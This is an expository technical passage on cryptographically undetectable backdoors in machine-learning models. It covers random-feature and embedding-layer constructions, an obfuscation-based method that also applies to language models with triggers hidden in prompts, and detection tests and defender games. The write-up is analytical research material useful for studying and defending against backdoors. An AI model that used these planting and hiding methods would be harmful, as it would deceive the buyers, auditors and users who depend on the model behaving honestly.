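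Goldwasser and colleagues offer this as a sketch, and it has two weaknesses. First, the honest procedure is a poor classifier. With 10,000 units, nearly all inputs of length 1 score within a few hundredths of 0.4, whatever they represent, so the threshold barely separates them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the procedure as a simple heuristic or a starting point for further training. Second, the key gives its holder very little advantage. An outsider who multiplies every coordinate of the input by 5 makes a change of the same length, 4, and gets the same score, 2. Changing a single coordinate by about 4.9 has nearly the same effect.

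### What the theorem requires

Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper, which covers the random-feature backdoor, concerns one training procedure. Each of its premises excludes models that people use.

The network has a single hidden layer, and training must leave the first layer as it was drawn. Practitioners usually go on to adjust every layer by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the error. These changes can easily destroy the weights' alignment with the key. If the key has length 20, random changes of 0.025 to the weights, a fortieth of their typical size, shift each inner product by about 0.5. This is enough to turn a half-integer into a whole number, so that the feature no longer flips. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can make the signature backdoor survive gradient descent, but they left open whether the white-box backdoors can be made to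 survive it.

The honest first layer must also follow a known random distribution, and the planter needs a second distribution that looks the same but has a usable secret. Such a second distribution exists for Gaussian weights with cosine units. A layer already trained on photographs does not come from any specified distribution, so the planter has no distribution to imitate.

A further premise, Assumption 6.1, ensures that the backdoor works on every input. It requires each valid input's score to be at least some distance from zero, where the distance may shrink as m grows but no faster than a fixed power of 1/m. Without this margin, the small errors in the flipped features could outweigh the score. The score varies continuously with the input, so if the valid inputs form one connected region and the classifier gives both answers there, the score must be zero somewhere in that region. The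 assumption can therefore hold only when gaps separate the valid inputs, as they do for forms filled in with whole numbers. Otherwise, the backdoor is guaranteed to work only on inputs that have this margin. The proof of undetectability does not use the assumption, so only activation is affected. Inputs close to the boundary are not much of an obstacle for a planter, because ordinary search methods can find adversarial examples for them.

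The last premise is that the planter controls the random numbers used in training. The theorem holds even if the planter must use the client's own data and the prescribed training code. A cryptographic proof that the planter ran this code correctly would therefore not exclude the backdoor unless it also covered the source of randomness. If the client supplied certified random numbers, the planter would have nothing to tamper with.

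Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorem applies to every training procedure if the detector can only submit queries. If the detector can read the weights (the white-box setting), they prove undetectability for random Fourier features and sketch a proof for the ReLU procedure. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, describe the white-box result as covering a limited class of models. Papers from 2026 target pre-trained image classifiers instead, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that these papers use different assumptions.

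### Outsiders can do better without the key

A backdoor is worth planting only if the key gives its holder an advantage over others. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what an outsider could do to a random-feature classifier without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that outsiders can efficiently outdo the key holder in this construction, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

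The similarity formula for the features helps explain how this can happen. If any input is moved half a unit in a random direction, each feature keeps, on average over such moves, less than one per cent of its original value, and so does the score. So if the score was clearly positive or negative, the moves cannot all preserve its sign, and typically about half of them reverse it. An outsider can make a few random moves, run the classifier on each result, and keep one that gives the opposite answer. Moving a single coordinate by half a unit changes the features just as much, because the weights attached to that coordinate are independent Gaussian values.

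In the example with a million coordinates, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20. The outsider changes one coordinate by half a unit. Rescaling the inputs does not help the planter, since it stretches both changes by the same factor. A longer key, which the hardness of CLWE requires in higher dimensions, makes the planter's change even larger relative to the outsider's.

The calculation also weakens one argument for the significance of the 2022 result. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples, which they put at roughly √d. But the geometric argument behind √d gives only an upper limit, and classifiers with these features can have adversarial examples that need far smaller changes.

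The theorem remains true because honest random-feature classifiers have the same weakness, but this makes the value of the secret key doubtful. The key's one practical advantage is that it works on nearly every input without any access to the model. Without the key, an applicant who cannot query the bank's classifier would have to submit a random change, which would work about half the time.

### The construction in working code

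Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, built both the random-feature and the ReLU backdoor and found no loss of accuracy from either. In September 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reported a complete version of the random-feature backdoor, written with standard numerical software for Python.

The 2026 study's main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key that changes 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs and an honest one on 68.4 per cent. Adding the key flipped the answer for only 87 per cent of inputs, although under the theorem it should flip the answer for all of them. This happened because the pancakes were too thick. The planter has to fix the tolerance τ before training, without knowing how close to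 zero the scores will come, and the program used the largest value allowed, 0.1. With 1,200 features, this made the possible error in the score far too large to ignore. Reducing τ to 0.001 raised the share of flipped answers to 99.9 per cent.

Thinner pancakes are harder to produce by trial and error. The simplest sampler draws Gaussian vectors and keeps those that land near a half-integer, which would have taken between ten million and a hundred million draws per model for keys with 32 or more coordinates. The researchers therefore derived a direct method that picks a layer with the right probability and then places a point on it. This method wastes no draws, so planting this backdoor takes little computation.

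As a control, the researchers also added random vectors of the same size as the key, which flipped 49 per cent of the answers. They treat this as the chance level and as evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to its key. The result also fits Christ and Gunn's objection, because if a random vector succeeds about half the time, an outsider who can query the model needs about two attempts on average.

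The researchers ran six statistical tests for traces of the backdoor, three on the first-layer weights and three on the classifier's outputs. None found a significant difference from an honest model. The result was the same in ten configurations with up to 128 input coordinates and keys of up to 40. The tests also found no significant difference between two honest models. This suggests that they do not raise false alarms, but it cannot show that they would detect a real backdoor.

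The results of these six tests warrant caution because the theorem covers every efficient detection algorithm, whereas the tests check general features such as whether the weights follow a bell curve. None of them searches for a hidden direction with periodic layers, as a CLWE solver would. The researchers chose the sizes for convenience and warn that their results don't show whether CLWE is hard at 64 or 128 dimensions. A bank that suspected this construction in so small a model would do better to attack the CLWE problem directly.

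## Would a detector with unlimited computing power find the backdoor?

A detector with unlimited computing power would find the random-feature backdoor, which is hidden only by the amount of computation the search requires. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) proves that brute-force search over all directions recovers the hidden direction of Gaussian pancakes from a modest (polynomial) number of samples. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate keys if each key is written to four decimal places. If the model has 1,000 honest features and the tolerance is a few thousandths, each candidate has a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of producing the half-integer pattern, so almost certainly none of them does.

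In a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoored networks that are statistically close to honest ones, so even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart. They still need a hardness assumption to stop outsiders from doing what the key holder can do, but not to hide the backdoor.

### Different inputs, nearly equal outputs

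In the backdoors described so far, a small change to the input causes a large change in the output, whereas in this one a large change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged. The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and activating the backdoor replaces an input x with x + z, which is a distance of √n from x. This matters for embedding models, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. A system that recognises items by comparing these lists would mistake x + z for x.

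Whether the two inputs differ meaningfully depends on the data. A change of one grey level in every pixel is invisible, and a good model should ignore it. The key holder can instead add 20z, which produces visible noise but makes the bound on the difference in outputs only 20 times as large.

The networks must satisfy three constraints.

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns of independent standard Gaussian values, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves A unchanged.
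- The later layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by factors within fixed limits.
- Inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random first layer is a reasonable way to compress data because its matrix roughly preserves the distances, up to a common scale, between points chosen independently of the matrix. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved this lemma in 1984.

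The inputs must be whole numbers. A has more columns than rows, so one can use linear algebra to quickly find a non-zero vector that A maps to zero. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could add this vector to x and leave the output unchanged. The range must be bounded too, because otherwise one could scale the vector up until its entries are whole numbers, as Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*.

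The constraint on the later layers prevents outsiders from finding nearly equal outputs there instead. It also rules out many ordinary models, because no layer after the first may reduce the number of values. The bank's loan classifier does not qualify because it ends in a single "approve" or "refuse".

### Drawing the key before the matrix

The key z splits the n entries of a row of A into two groups, and the inner product of the row with z is the difference between the groups' sums. With 10,000 Gaussian entries and a random split, this difference is typically about 100. It is difficult to find a split that makes the two sums nearly equal for a given row, and z must do so for all m rows at once. The planter avoids this search by choosing z first and then drawing rows for which z gives nearly equal sums.

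1. Draw z at random from the 2ⁿ possible lists of signs.
2. For each row, draw a target b from a Gaussian distribution with variance n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n. The number κ is tiny and sets the quality of the balance.
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian row g, and add the multiple of z that makes the inner product exactly b:

a = g + ((b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n) z.

For example, let g = (0.9, −0.3, 0.5, 0.7), z = (+1, +1, −1, +1) and b = 0. The inner product of g and z is 0.8, so the planter subtracts 0.2z from g. The result is (0.7, −0.5, 0.7, 0.5), whose inner product with z is zero. In a row of 10,000 values, the correction changes each value by about 0.01.

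The planter uses the resulting matrix as the first layer and trains the other layers honestly. This training cannot make the backdoored network easier to tell apart from an honest one, since a detector that has the matrix could do the training itself. Whether the detector can find the backdoor therefore depends only on how much the planted matrix differs from an honest one.

### Honest matrices have such vectors too

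Let n = 10,000 and m = 100, and set κ to 2.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. A fixed sign vector balances one honest row this well with probability of about 2⁻⁹⁹, and all 100 rows with probability of about 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign vectors, so an honest matrix, with nothing planted in it, has on average about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) sign vectors that work as well as a planted key.

Nobody knows how to find them either. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) study the gap between the balance that exists and the balance an efficient search can reach. One of their algorithms reads the matrix column by column and, in its simplest form, adds or subtracts each column, whichever keeps the running total shorter. The full version reaches a κ of about √(m/n), or 0.1 in the example, whereas a κ of 10⁻³⁰ exists. Allowing an outsider to use whole numbers up to B instead of just signs improves the search by about a factor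 of B.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that no efficient algorithm does much better. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, if standard lattice problems are hard, efficient algorithms cannot get far below 1/(B√n), which is 0.01 here for B = 1. This extends work by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*. A separate argument, based on how solutions are arranged, covers the range between 0.01 and 0.1, but it applies only to restricted kinds of algorithm, including ones that permanently set each entry as they read the corresponding column.

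### From counting solutions to a bound on every detector

Honest matrices also have such vectors, but the planter's matrices are not distributed exactly like honest ones. The planter can arrive at a matrix A using any sign vector that balances it well enough as the key, so matrices with many such vectors come up more often than they do among honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the planted probability density of A is proportional to its honest density times N(A), the number of these vectors.

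If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical. Suppose there were only two matrices, one with 9 solutions and one with 11, and honest sampling produced each half the time. The planter would produce the first 45 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent, so the total variation distance would be 0.05. Proving that the distributions are close therefore requires showing that N(A), the number of solutions for A, is rarely far from its average.

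Cryptographers have planted secrets in hash functions for decades. In those functions, algebraic symmetry gives every instance the same or nearly the same number of solutions. Arithmetic with real numbers lacks this symmetry. A maps similar inputs to similar outputs, so solutions are correlated and their number varies from instance to instance.

The proof measures the fluctuation by comparing the average of N² with the square of the average of N. N² is the number of pairs of solutions. If two sign vectors have correlation ρ, the chance that both balance all m rows is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2) times what it would be if the two events were independent. For two random sign vectors with 10,000 entries, ρ is typically about 0.01, which gives a factor of 1.005. Very similar vectors have much larger factors, but they are so rare that most of the fluctuation comes from the huge number of almost uncorrelated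 pairs.

With all pairs included, the proof bounds the ratio of the two averages by about 1.034 in this example. A standard inequality then limits the total variation distance to √(½ ln 1.034), or about 0.13. In general, the bound on the distance is √(m/n) up to constants and a logarithmic factor. This bound holds for every detector, whatever its running time.

The distance tends to zero only if m grows more slowly than n. For a closely related problem in which m/n stays fixed, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) show in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* that any event whose probability tends to zero for honest matrices also has probability tending to zero for planted ones. A test could keep a constant advantage in that case, but its error rates could not both tend to zero.

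### A simple test with a small advantage

The bound cannot be improved much, because a simple test nearly reaches it. Planting removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the average sum of the row's squared values from n to about n − 1. In the example, the squares of all the first-layer weights add up to 1,000,000 on average in an honest network and to 999,900 in a backdoored one. The test classifies a network as backdoored if the sum is below 999,950.

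The sum also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the shift of 100 is hard to detect. The test has an advantage of about 0.03, which means it is right 51.4 per cent of the time if half the networks have a backdoor. The true distance in the example therefore lies between 0.03 and 0.13. The test's advantage is always at least a constant times √(m/n) (Theorem 4 of the paper).

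This advantage is small but not negligible in the technical sense, because it never falls faster than 1/√n. The backdoor is therefore detectable by the 2022 definition. Neither kind of guarantee is strictly stronger than the other. Against the random-feature backdoor, an efficient detector has almost no advantage and an unlimited one has full advantage, whereas here both have about the same advantage of a few per cent.

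An auditor can do better with several independently drawn models that are either all honest or all backdoored. The quantity that the proof bounds adds up over independent models before the square root is taken, so the limit on the total variation distance grows with √k for k models, from 0.13 for one model to about 0.41 for ten. If the simple test added up the squared weights of all the models, it would reach the right verdict 64 per cent of the time with 100 models and 87 per cent with 1,000.

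This holds only if the planter chooses each model's key independently. If the planter reused one key in two models, a detector with unlimited computing power could search for a sign vector that balances both matrices. Each honest matrix has about 10³⁰ solutions, but two honest matrices almost certainly have none in common, so finding a shared one would reveal the backdoor.

### How much the key is worth

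Bogdanov and colleagues measure what the key adds by defining backdoor strength as the ratio δ₁/δ₀. The key holder can take any input x and produce a different input whose output is at most δ₀ away from x's output. Without the key, an efficient algorithm that reads all the weights has only a negligible chance of finding any pair of different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other. A key is useful only if the strength is above 1, and Christ and Gunn's objection shows that the random-feature key fails this test.

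Theorem 7 combines the two guarantees. It applies to every efficient training procedure that satisfies the three constraints, provided that m grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n but more slowly than n. The planter can modify the procedure so that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

distance ≤ √(m/n) and strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β).

Here β, the distortion of the later layers, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which they stretch distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about 0.1. If β = 1, the strength is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰/1000, or 10²⁷.

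The guaranteed strength falls quickly with depth. The theorem uses leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small constant, often 0.01. With that constant, each layer can multiply the distortion by up to 100. If the layers add no other distortion, the guaranteed strength falls from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷ with ten layers and below 1 with fourteen. The real strength may be higher, since the calculation assumes the worst case in every layer.

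The theorem also assumes that the precision of the weights can grow with n. In the example, the planted inner products are around 10⁻²⁸. Rounding the finished weights to the common 32-bit format would introduce errors of about 10⁻⁶, so a planter would have to account for the format while planting or accept a much weaker key.

### Hiding and exclusive use have separate premises

Unlike the bound on the distance, the bound on δ₁ depends on an unproven assumption. Its proof is a reduction. Suppose an efficient outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs. Because the later layers cannot shrink distances much, the first layer must already have brought the inputs close together. Their difference is then a non-zero list of bounded whole numbers that A maps almost to zero, which contradicts the hardness assumption that nobody can find such a list efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues identify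 the underlying assumption as LWE, the lattice problem behind much post-quantum cryptography.

However, the assumption concerns honest matrices, and the outsider has a planted one. A total variation distance of 0.1 does not rule out an algorithm that succeeds on 5 per cent of planted matrices and fails on all honest ones. The comparison of N² with N shows that an algorithm that succeeds with probability p on planted matrices succeeds with probability at least about p² on honest ones. If p is non-negligible, so is p², which contradicts the assumption.

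An efficient algorithm for these lattice problems would therefore expose the random-feature backdoor, but not the one in the network of Bogdanov and colleagues. There, it could let outsiders find pairs of inputs like those the key provides, which would remove the key's advantage. Outsiders could find such pairs in honest networks too, so finding them would not help a detector determine whether anyone had planted a backdoor. Against an outsider with unlimited computing power, no key can have a strength above 1, because exhaustive search finds it.

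These results apply to a detector that sees only the model. Unlimited computation can help more when the defender also has a suspicious input. As with the random-feature backdoor, a defender can recover the key from one triggered input and its original.

Producing z is strong evidence that it was planted. Brute force might find one of the 10³⁰ natural solutions, but nobody with realistic computing power could do that. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using z as a proof of ownership. The trainer keeps z secret unless a dispute arises, then reveals it to a verifier, who queries the model twice, on the all-zero input and on z. Nearly equal outputs show that the claimant had the key. This works only once, because anyone who has seen z can make the same claim. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without disclosing it, would make the method reusable.

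The proof of ownership assumes that the first layer stays intact. In the example, adding random noise of about 0.1 to each weight, a tenth of its typical size, would shift every inner product with z by about 10. The key would then balance the rows no better than vectors that known algorithms can find, though the noise might also make the stolen model less accurate.

### Experiments outside the proven range

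Bogdanov and colleagues built an embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories. The first layer was a fixed matrix that reduced 784 pixel values to 256, and a penalty during training kept the later layers from distorting distances too much. The model could still learn useful features under these constraints. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings correctly classified about 89 per cent of test pictures, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. Compressing the range of grey levels to make room for a scaled-up key reduced the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. In their illustration, an ankle boot and its visibly altered version were much closer together in the embedding than two different ankle boots.

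The theorem guarantees very little for a network of this shape. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength of about 0.02, even if the later layers add no distortion. The researchers leave determining the actual distance for networks of such sizes to future work.

A second set of experiments tested how well outsiders could match the key on a single layer, with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. One method picked the shortest column of the matrix, another was the column-by-column algorithm, and a third took a vector that the matrix maps to zero and rounded its entries to signs. The column-by-column algorithm did best each time, but its result was still 200 to 400 million times as long as the planted one. The paper puts the strength at roughly 10⁹.

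The researchers also tried LLL, an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on matrices with up to 50 columns. LLL finds the key if κ is extremely small, but with n equal to 10m/3, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3).

These strengths exceed what Theorem 7 guarantees because the researchers made κ far smaller than the theorem allows. For n = 100 and m = 10, an honest matrix contains such a well-balanced sign vector with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. If an unlimited detector found one, that would show that somebody had planted it. The backdoors with the reported strengths are therefore not statistically hidden.

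Every row of a backdoored matrix with m = 30 passed a standard test for departures from the bell curve. But the test checks each row separately and does not search for a vector that balances them all. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can recognise these stronger backdoors, but they have not proved it. If they are right, hiding such a backdoor would depend on the detector's limited computing power, as it does for random features.

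## Can obfuscation hide a backdoor in any network?

The white-box backdoors described so far depend on a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They showed how to use obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code is hard to understand, to plant a backdoor in a network from any training procedure. Their backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that the 2022 paper had left as an open problem for natural training procedures. However, their theorem assumes that honest companies obfuscate their models too.

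### Programs with the same behaviour

An obfuscator turns a program into another program that computes the same function. Ideally, the new program would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and they proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two circuits (programs built from logic gates) that have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated circuit came from.

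For example, let P₀ compute x² − 1 and let P₁ compute (x − 1)(x + 1). If someone picks one by coin toss and obfuscates it, the recipient can do only negligibly better than guess which one it was. Let P₂ compute x² − 1 for every x except 7,919, where it returns 0. The definition doesn't require obfuscations of P₀ and P₂ to be indistinguishable, because their outputs differ on one input, even if that input is very hard to find.

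*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* gives another example. If a program prints its author's credit card number when it receives the input 0, every obfuscated version will too. If the number appears only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the obfuscated version should not reveal it.

### Why iO seemed too weak

Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating their signature backdoor, but wrote that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "are not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". They did not elaborate, but their definitions suggest two obstacles.

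One obstacle is that iO requires the original model h and the backdoored model h̃ to behave identically on all inputs, but they disagree on inputs that carry a valid signature for the opposite answer. There are exponentially many of these inputs, and the requirement covers them even though nobody without the signing key can find one.

The other obstacle is that ordinary training does not produce obfuscated programs. In a 2021 paper, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used obfuscation to build a model that is right on its training data and wrong everywhere else, yet hard to distinguish from one that generalises well. Goldwasser and colleagues object that such a model does not look like the output of a natural training algorithm.

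Kalavasis and colleagues overcome the first obstacle by using an intermediate circuit in their proof. They avoid the second by redefining honest training.

### Adding a step before obfuscation

In their setting, an honest company prepares a model as follows.

1. Train a network f by any method.
2. Convert f into a circuit C that reads each input value to a fixed number of binary digits.
3. Obfuscate C with iO.
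4. Convert the result back into a neural network and deliver it.

A planter does the same but replaces C with a backdoored circuit C̃ just before the obfuscation. To build C̃, the planter divides the bits of an input into three parts, x = (w, u, σ). The high-order bits of all the values form w, and the low-order bits hold u and σ. If w contains the first 20 bits of each value, changing the remaining bits shifts a value by less than a millionth of its range.

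The planter also needs a pseudorandom generator (PRG), a function that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The planter picks a secret seed s\*, computes PRG(s\*), and generates a signing key and a verification key vk. The backdoored circuit is then

C̃(w, u, σ) = c if PRG(u) = PRG(s\*) and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts, and

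C̃(w, u, σ) = C(w, u, σ) otherwise.

Here c is an output the planter chose in advance, such as "approve". To activate the backdoor on an application, the key holder writes s\* into u and a signature on w into σ. This changes no value by more than a chosen tolerance and brings the network's output within that tolerance of c.

The input must have enough spare bits to hold the mark, as with the signature backdoor of 2022. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, which would fit in 20 numerical fields with 32 spare bits each. The theorem assumes that inputs are real numbers, which can have as many digits as needed.

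### From the honest network to the backdoored one

The honest and backdoored circuits behave differently, so iO alone does not guarantee that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The proof therefore introduces a third circuit, C_r, which is the same as C̃ except that it compares PRG(u) with a truly random string r of 2λ bits instead of with PRG(s\*).

**Honest circuit to C_r.** For λ = 128, the generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings r, so the probability that a random r is an output is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If r is not an output, no u satisfies PRG(u) = r, so the check fails on every input and C_r computes the same function as C. By the definition of iO, no efficient detector can then tell their obfuscated versions apart.

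C_r and the backdoored circuit differ only in whether the stored string is random or came from the generator. Suppose an efficient detector could tell the two obfuscated circuits apart. Anyone could then test whether a given string was random by building the circuit around that string, obfuscating the circuit and running the detector. This would break the generator. The test does not require the seed, because the circuit stores only the string.

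The detector's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages in these two steps, which is negligible. Converting the circuits back into networks doesn't help the detector, since it could have done the conversion itself.

The random string is essential to this argument. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the planter can't simply put a logical formula into the circuit and have the backdoor open for any input that satisfies it. For any fixed formula that has a solution, there is a short detector with that solution written into it, even though deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is believed to be hard in general. Undetectability needs a problem that is hard for randomly drawn instances, and the generator provides one.

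The proof does not use the signature check, which makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction. The paper describes obfuscation as essential for non-replicability too, on the grounds that someone reading the circuit could otherwise see the secret signing key. This seems mistaken, because the circuit needs only PRG(s\*) and the public verification key, and neither allows a reader to make a trigger. Obfuscation is needed to hide that the check exists.

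The description of the honest procedure also omits a small step. Since iO covers only circuits of equal size, an honest company must pad its circuit with idle gates until it is as large as a backdoored one.

Like the random-feature backdoor, this one is hidden only from efficient detectors. A detector with unlimited computing power could try every combination of low-order bits and find the few that force the answer c.

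### Language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return probabilities for the next one. The backdoored circuit contains two complete models, an honest one and a malicious one that produces the output when the prompt contains the secret seed.

Text has no low-order bits in which to put a seed, so the construction uses steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. It assumes one function that hides a string of bits in a prompt and another that recovers it. The paper does not build these functions but suggests encoding the bits in spelling, with a correctly spelled word for 0 and a common typo for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then require 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a casual reader would notice.

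The formal definition requires only that the hidden bits can be recovered, not that the altered prompt resembles the original. A function that overwrote part of the prompt with the seed would qualify. The theorem guarantees that the model appears to have no backdoor, but not that the triggered prompts appear ordinary. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a second language model could remove the trigger by correcting typos. They expect modified attacks could get around such a defence, but do not prove it.

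This version is also replicable. It omits the signature, because text has no obvious division into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature, so anyone who knows how to read the hidden bits can copy the seed from one triggered prompt. It also requires more padding. If the two models are equally large, an honest provider must add enough gates that do nothing to roughly double the size of its circuit.

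A weaker goal is to make a backdoor "unelicitable". *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy et al., 2024) defines this as preventing a defender from triggering the backdoor even with full access to the weights. The defender may still be able to detect the backdoor.

### What an auditor would notice

An auditor expecting ordinary trained weights would immediately see that a network from this procedure is unusual, because its weights implement logic gates. The conversion from circuit to network leaves other traces too. To read the binary digits of an input, the network multiplies by 2^ℓ, where ℓ is larger than the number of digits it reads. This can fail when a value lies close to the boundary between two digits, so the network runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n values (41 copies for a form with 20 fields) and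 outputs the median.

These traces show that the company obfuscated its model, but not that it planted a backdoor, since an honest obfuscated model has them too. If obfuscation is normal practice, the auditor learns nothing from them. If the bank ordered a network trained by gradient descent, the auditor can reject the delivery without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. Whether the file counts as undetectable therefore depends on which honest training procedure it is compared with.

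Undetectability theorems must restrict the honest training procedure in some way. Kalavasis and colleagues call white-box undetectability "unlikely" for arbitrary training procedures, and for some it is impossible. For example, a procedure could ignore its data and always return the same network, which approves every application. To remain undetected, a planter would almost always have to deliver exactly that network, and no trigger can make it refuse an application.

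The paper's published title reflects the restriction by referring to "obfuscated neural networks". An earlier abstract, under the title *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, presented the method as a general strategy for neural networks and did not mention that the honest models were obfuscated.

### Would an honest company obfuscate its models?

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Many developers of language models keep their weights secret and answer customers' queries on their own computers. If they could obfuscate a model well enough, they could hand it over without revealing how it works, and customers would pay for the computing. Obfuscation would also make it harder to extract private training data from the weights, although it would not stop attacks that use only the model's answers. As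 a precedent, they cite Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes as machine code without the source.

These reasons support obfuscation in general better than they support iO. Compiling a program into machine code makes it harder to read, but does not meet the definition of iO that the proof depends on. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether practical obfuscation methods, or cryptography weaker than iO, could hide the backdoor. The commercial argument also relies on an ideal in which code reveals no more than queries do. iO guarantees only that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour, which may still be more than a company wants to disclose.

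Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the setting because even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. They describe these models as "more contrived and less natural" than the ones in their own theorem, and the construction as inefficient and far from practical. Their own models have unusual constraints too, but a company might adopt those to make a model cheaper or more robust. For now, no company has a comparable reason to apply iO to a large network, given the expense.

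The criticism concerns the theorem's relevance, not its correctness. That objection would be weaker if iO became computationally efficient, because companies would then have a real reason to use it.

### A buyer who specifies the model

If the bank's contract fixes the architecture and the distribution from which the company must draw the initial weights, an obfuscated network does not meet its terms, with or without a backdoor. Neither does a network with an added signature check.

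The random-feature backdoor passes this test if the contract specifies a layer of cosine units with Gaussian weights. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction also passes if the contract specifies a fixed Gaussian first layer, apart from a small statistical difference. To rule out both, the bank would also have to control the random numbers.

If the contract instead requires gradient descent on every layer, none of these white-box theorems applies. Such a network may still be unsafe, since nobody has proved that its backdoors are detectable. So the most general white-box theorem covers a kind of model that the bank can easily refuse, while the theorems about more natural models cover only a few architectures.

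A bank that accepts obfuscation can no longer find backdoors or check from the weights whether the company used the architecture the bank ordered. It could ask for the trained network f and the random numbers used in the obfuscation, repeat the conversion, and compare the result with the delivered file. Any circuit added between training and obfuscation would show up as a mismatch. The theorem does not rule out this check, because it assumes the detector has only the finished network. But an honest company that obfuscates its model to keep f secret would not want to hand f to the bank. It might agree to let an independent auditor make the comparison, although f could still contain a backdoor of another kind.

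## What changes when the defender only has to judge one suspicious input?

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor may still be able to catch the backdoor in use, because it only needs to know whether the backdoor changed the model's answer to one application. Christiano and colleagues model this task as a game between an attacker and a defender, and determine, up to a constant factor, how often a defender with unlimited computing power can win.

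### The game

Both players know a class of functions, each of which takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. The attacker also knows the defender's method. The game has four steps.

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs that D produces.
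4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender must say which pair it has.

If f\* breaks either condition in step 3, the defender wins whenever it receives f\*. The defender sees the full description of the function it receives and can draw more inputs from D, labeled by that function, but it never sees the other function. It can win half the time by guessing. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

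In the bank example, the company starts with an honest classifier. A customer then submits an ordinary application that the company did not choose and may not alter. The company changes the classifier so that it gives this application the opposite answer and almost all others the same answer as before.

If the defender knew f's output on the input it received, it could win by comparing that with the output of the function it was given, since the two differ exactly when the pair is backdoored. The defender therefore has to recover f's output on one input from a function that agrees with f on almost all inputs. A smaller ε makes this easier, but it also makes the backdoor less likely to show up in an accuracy test.

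### Why chance has to draw the trigger

Christiano and colleagues use a simple class of functions to show that the order of the steps matters a great deal. For each input a, the class contains an indicator function that returns 1 on a and 0 on every other input. Suppose inputs have 20 bits, so there are about a million of them, and all are equally likely under D.

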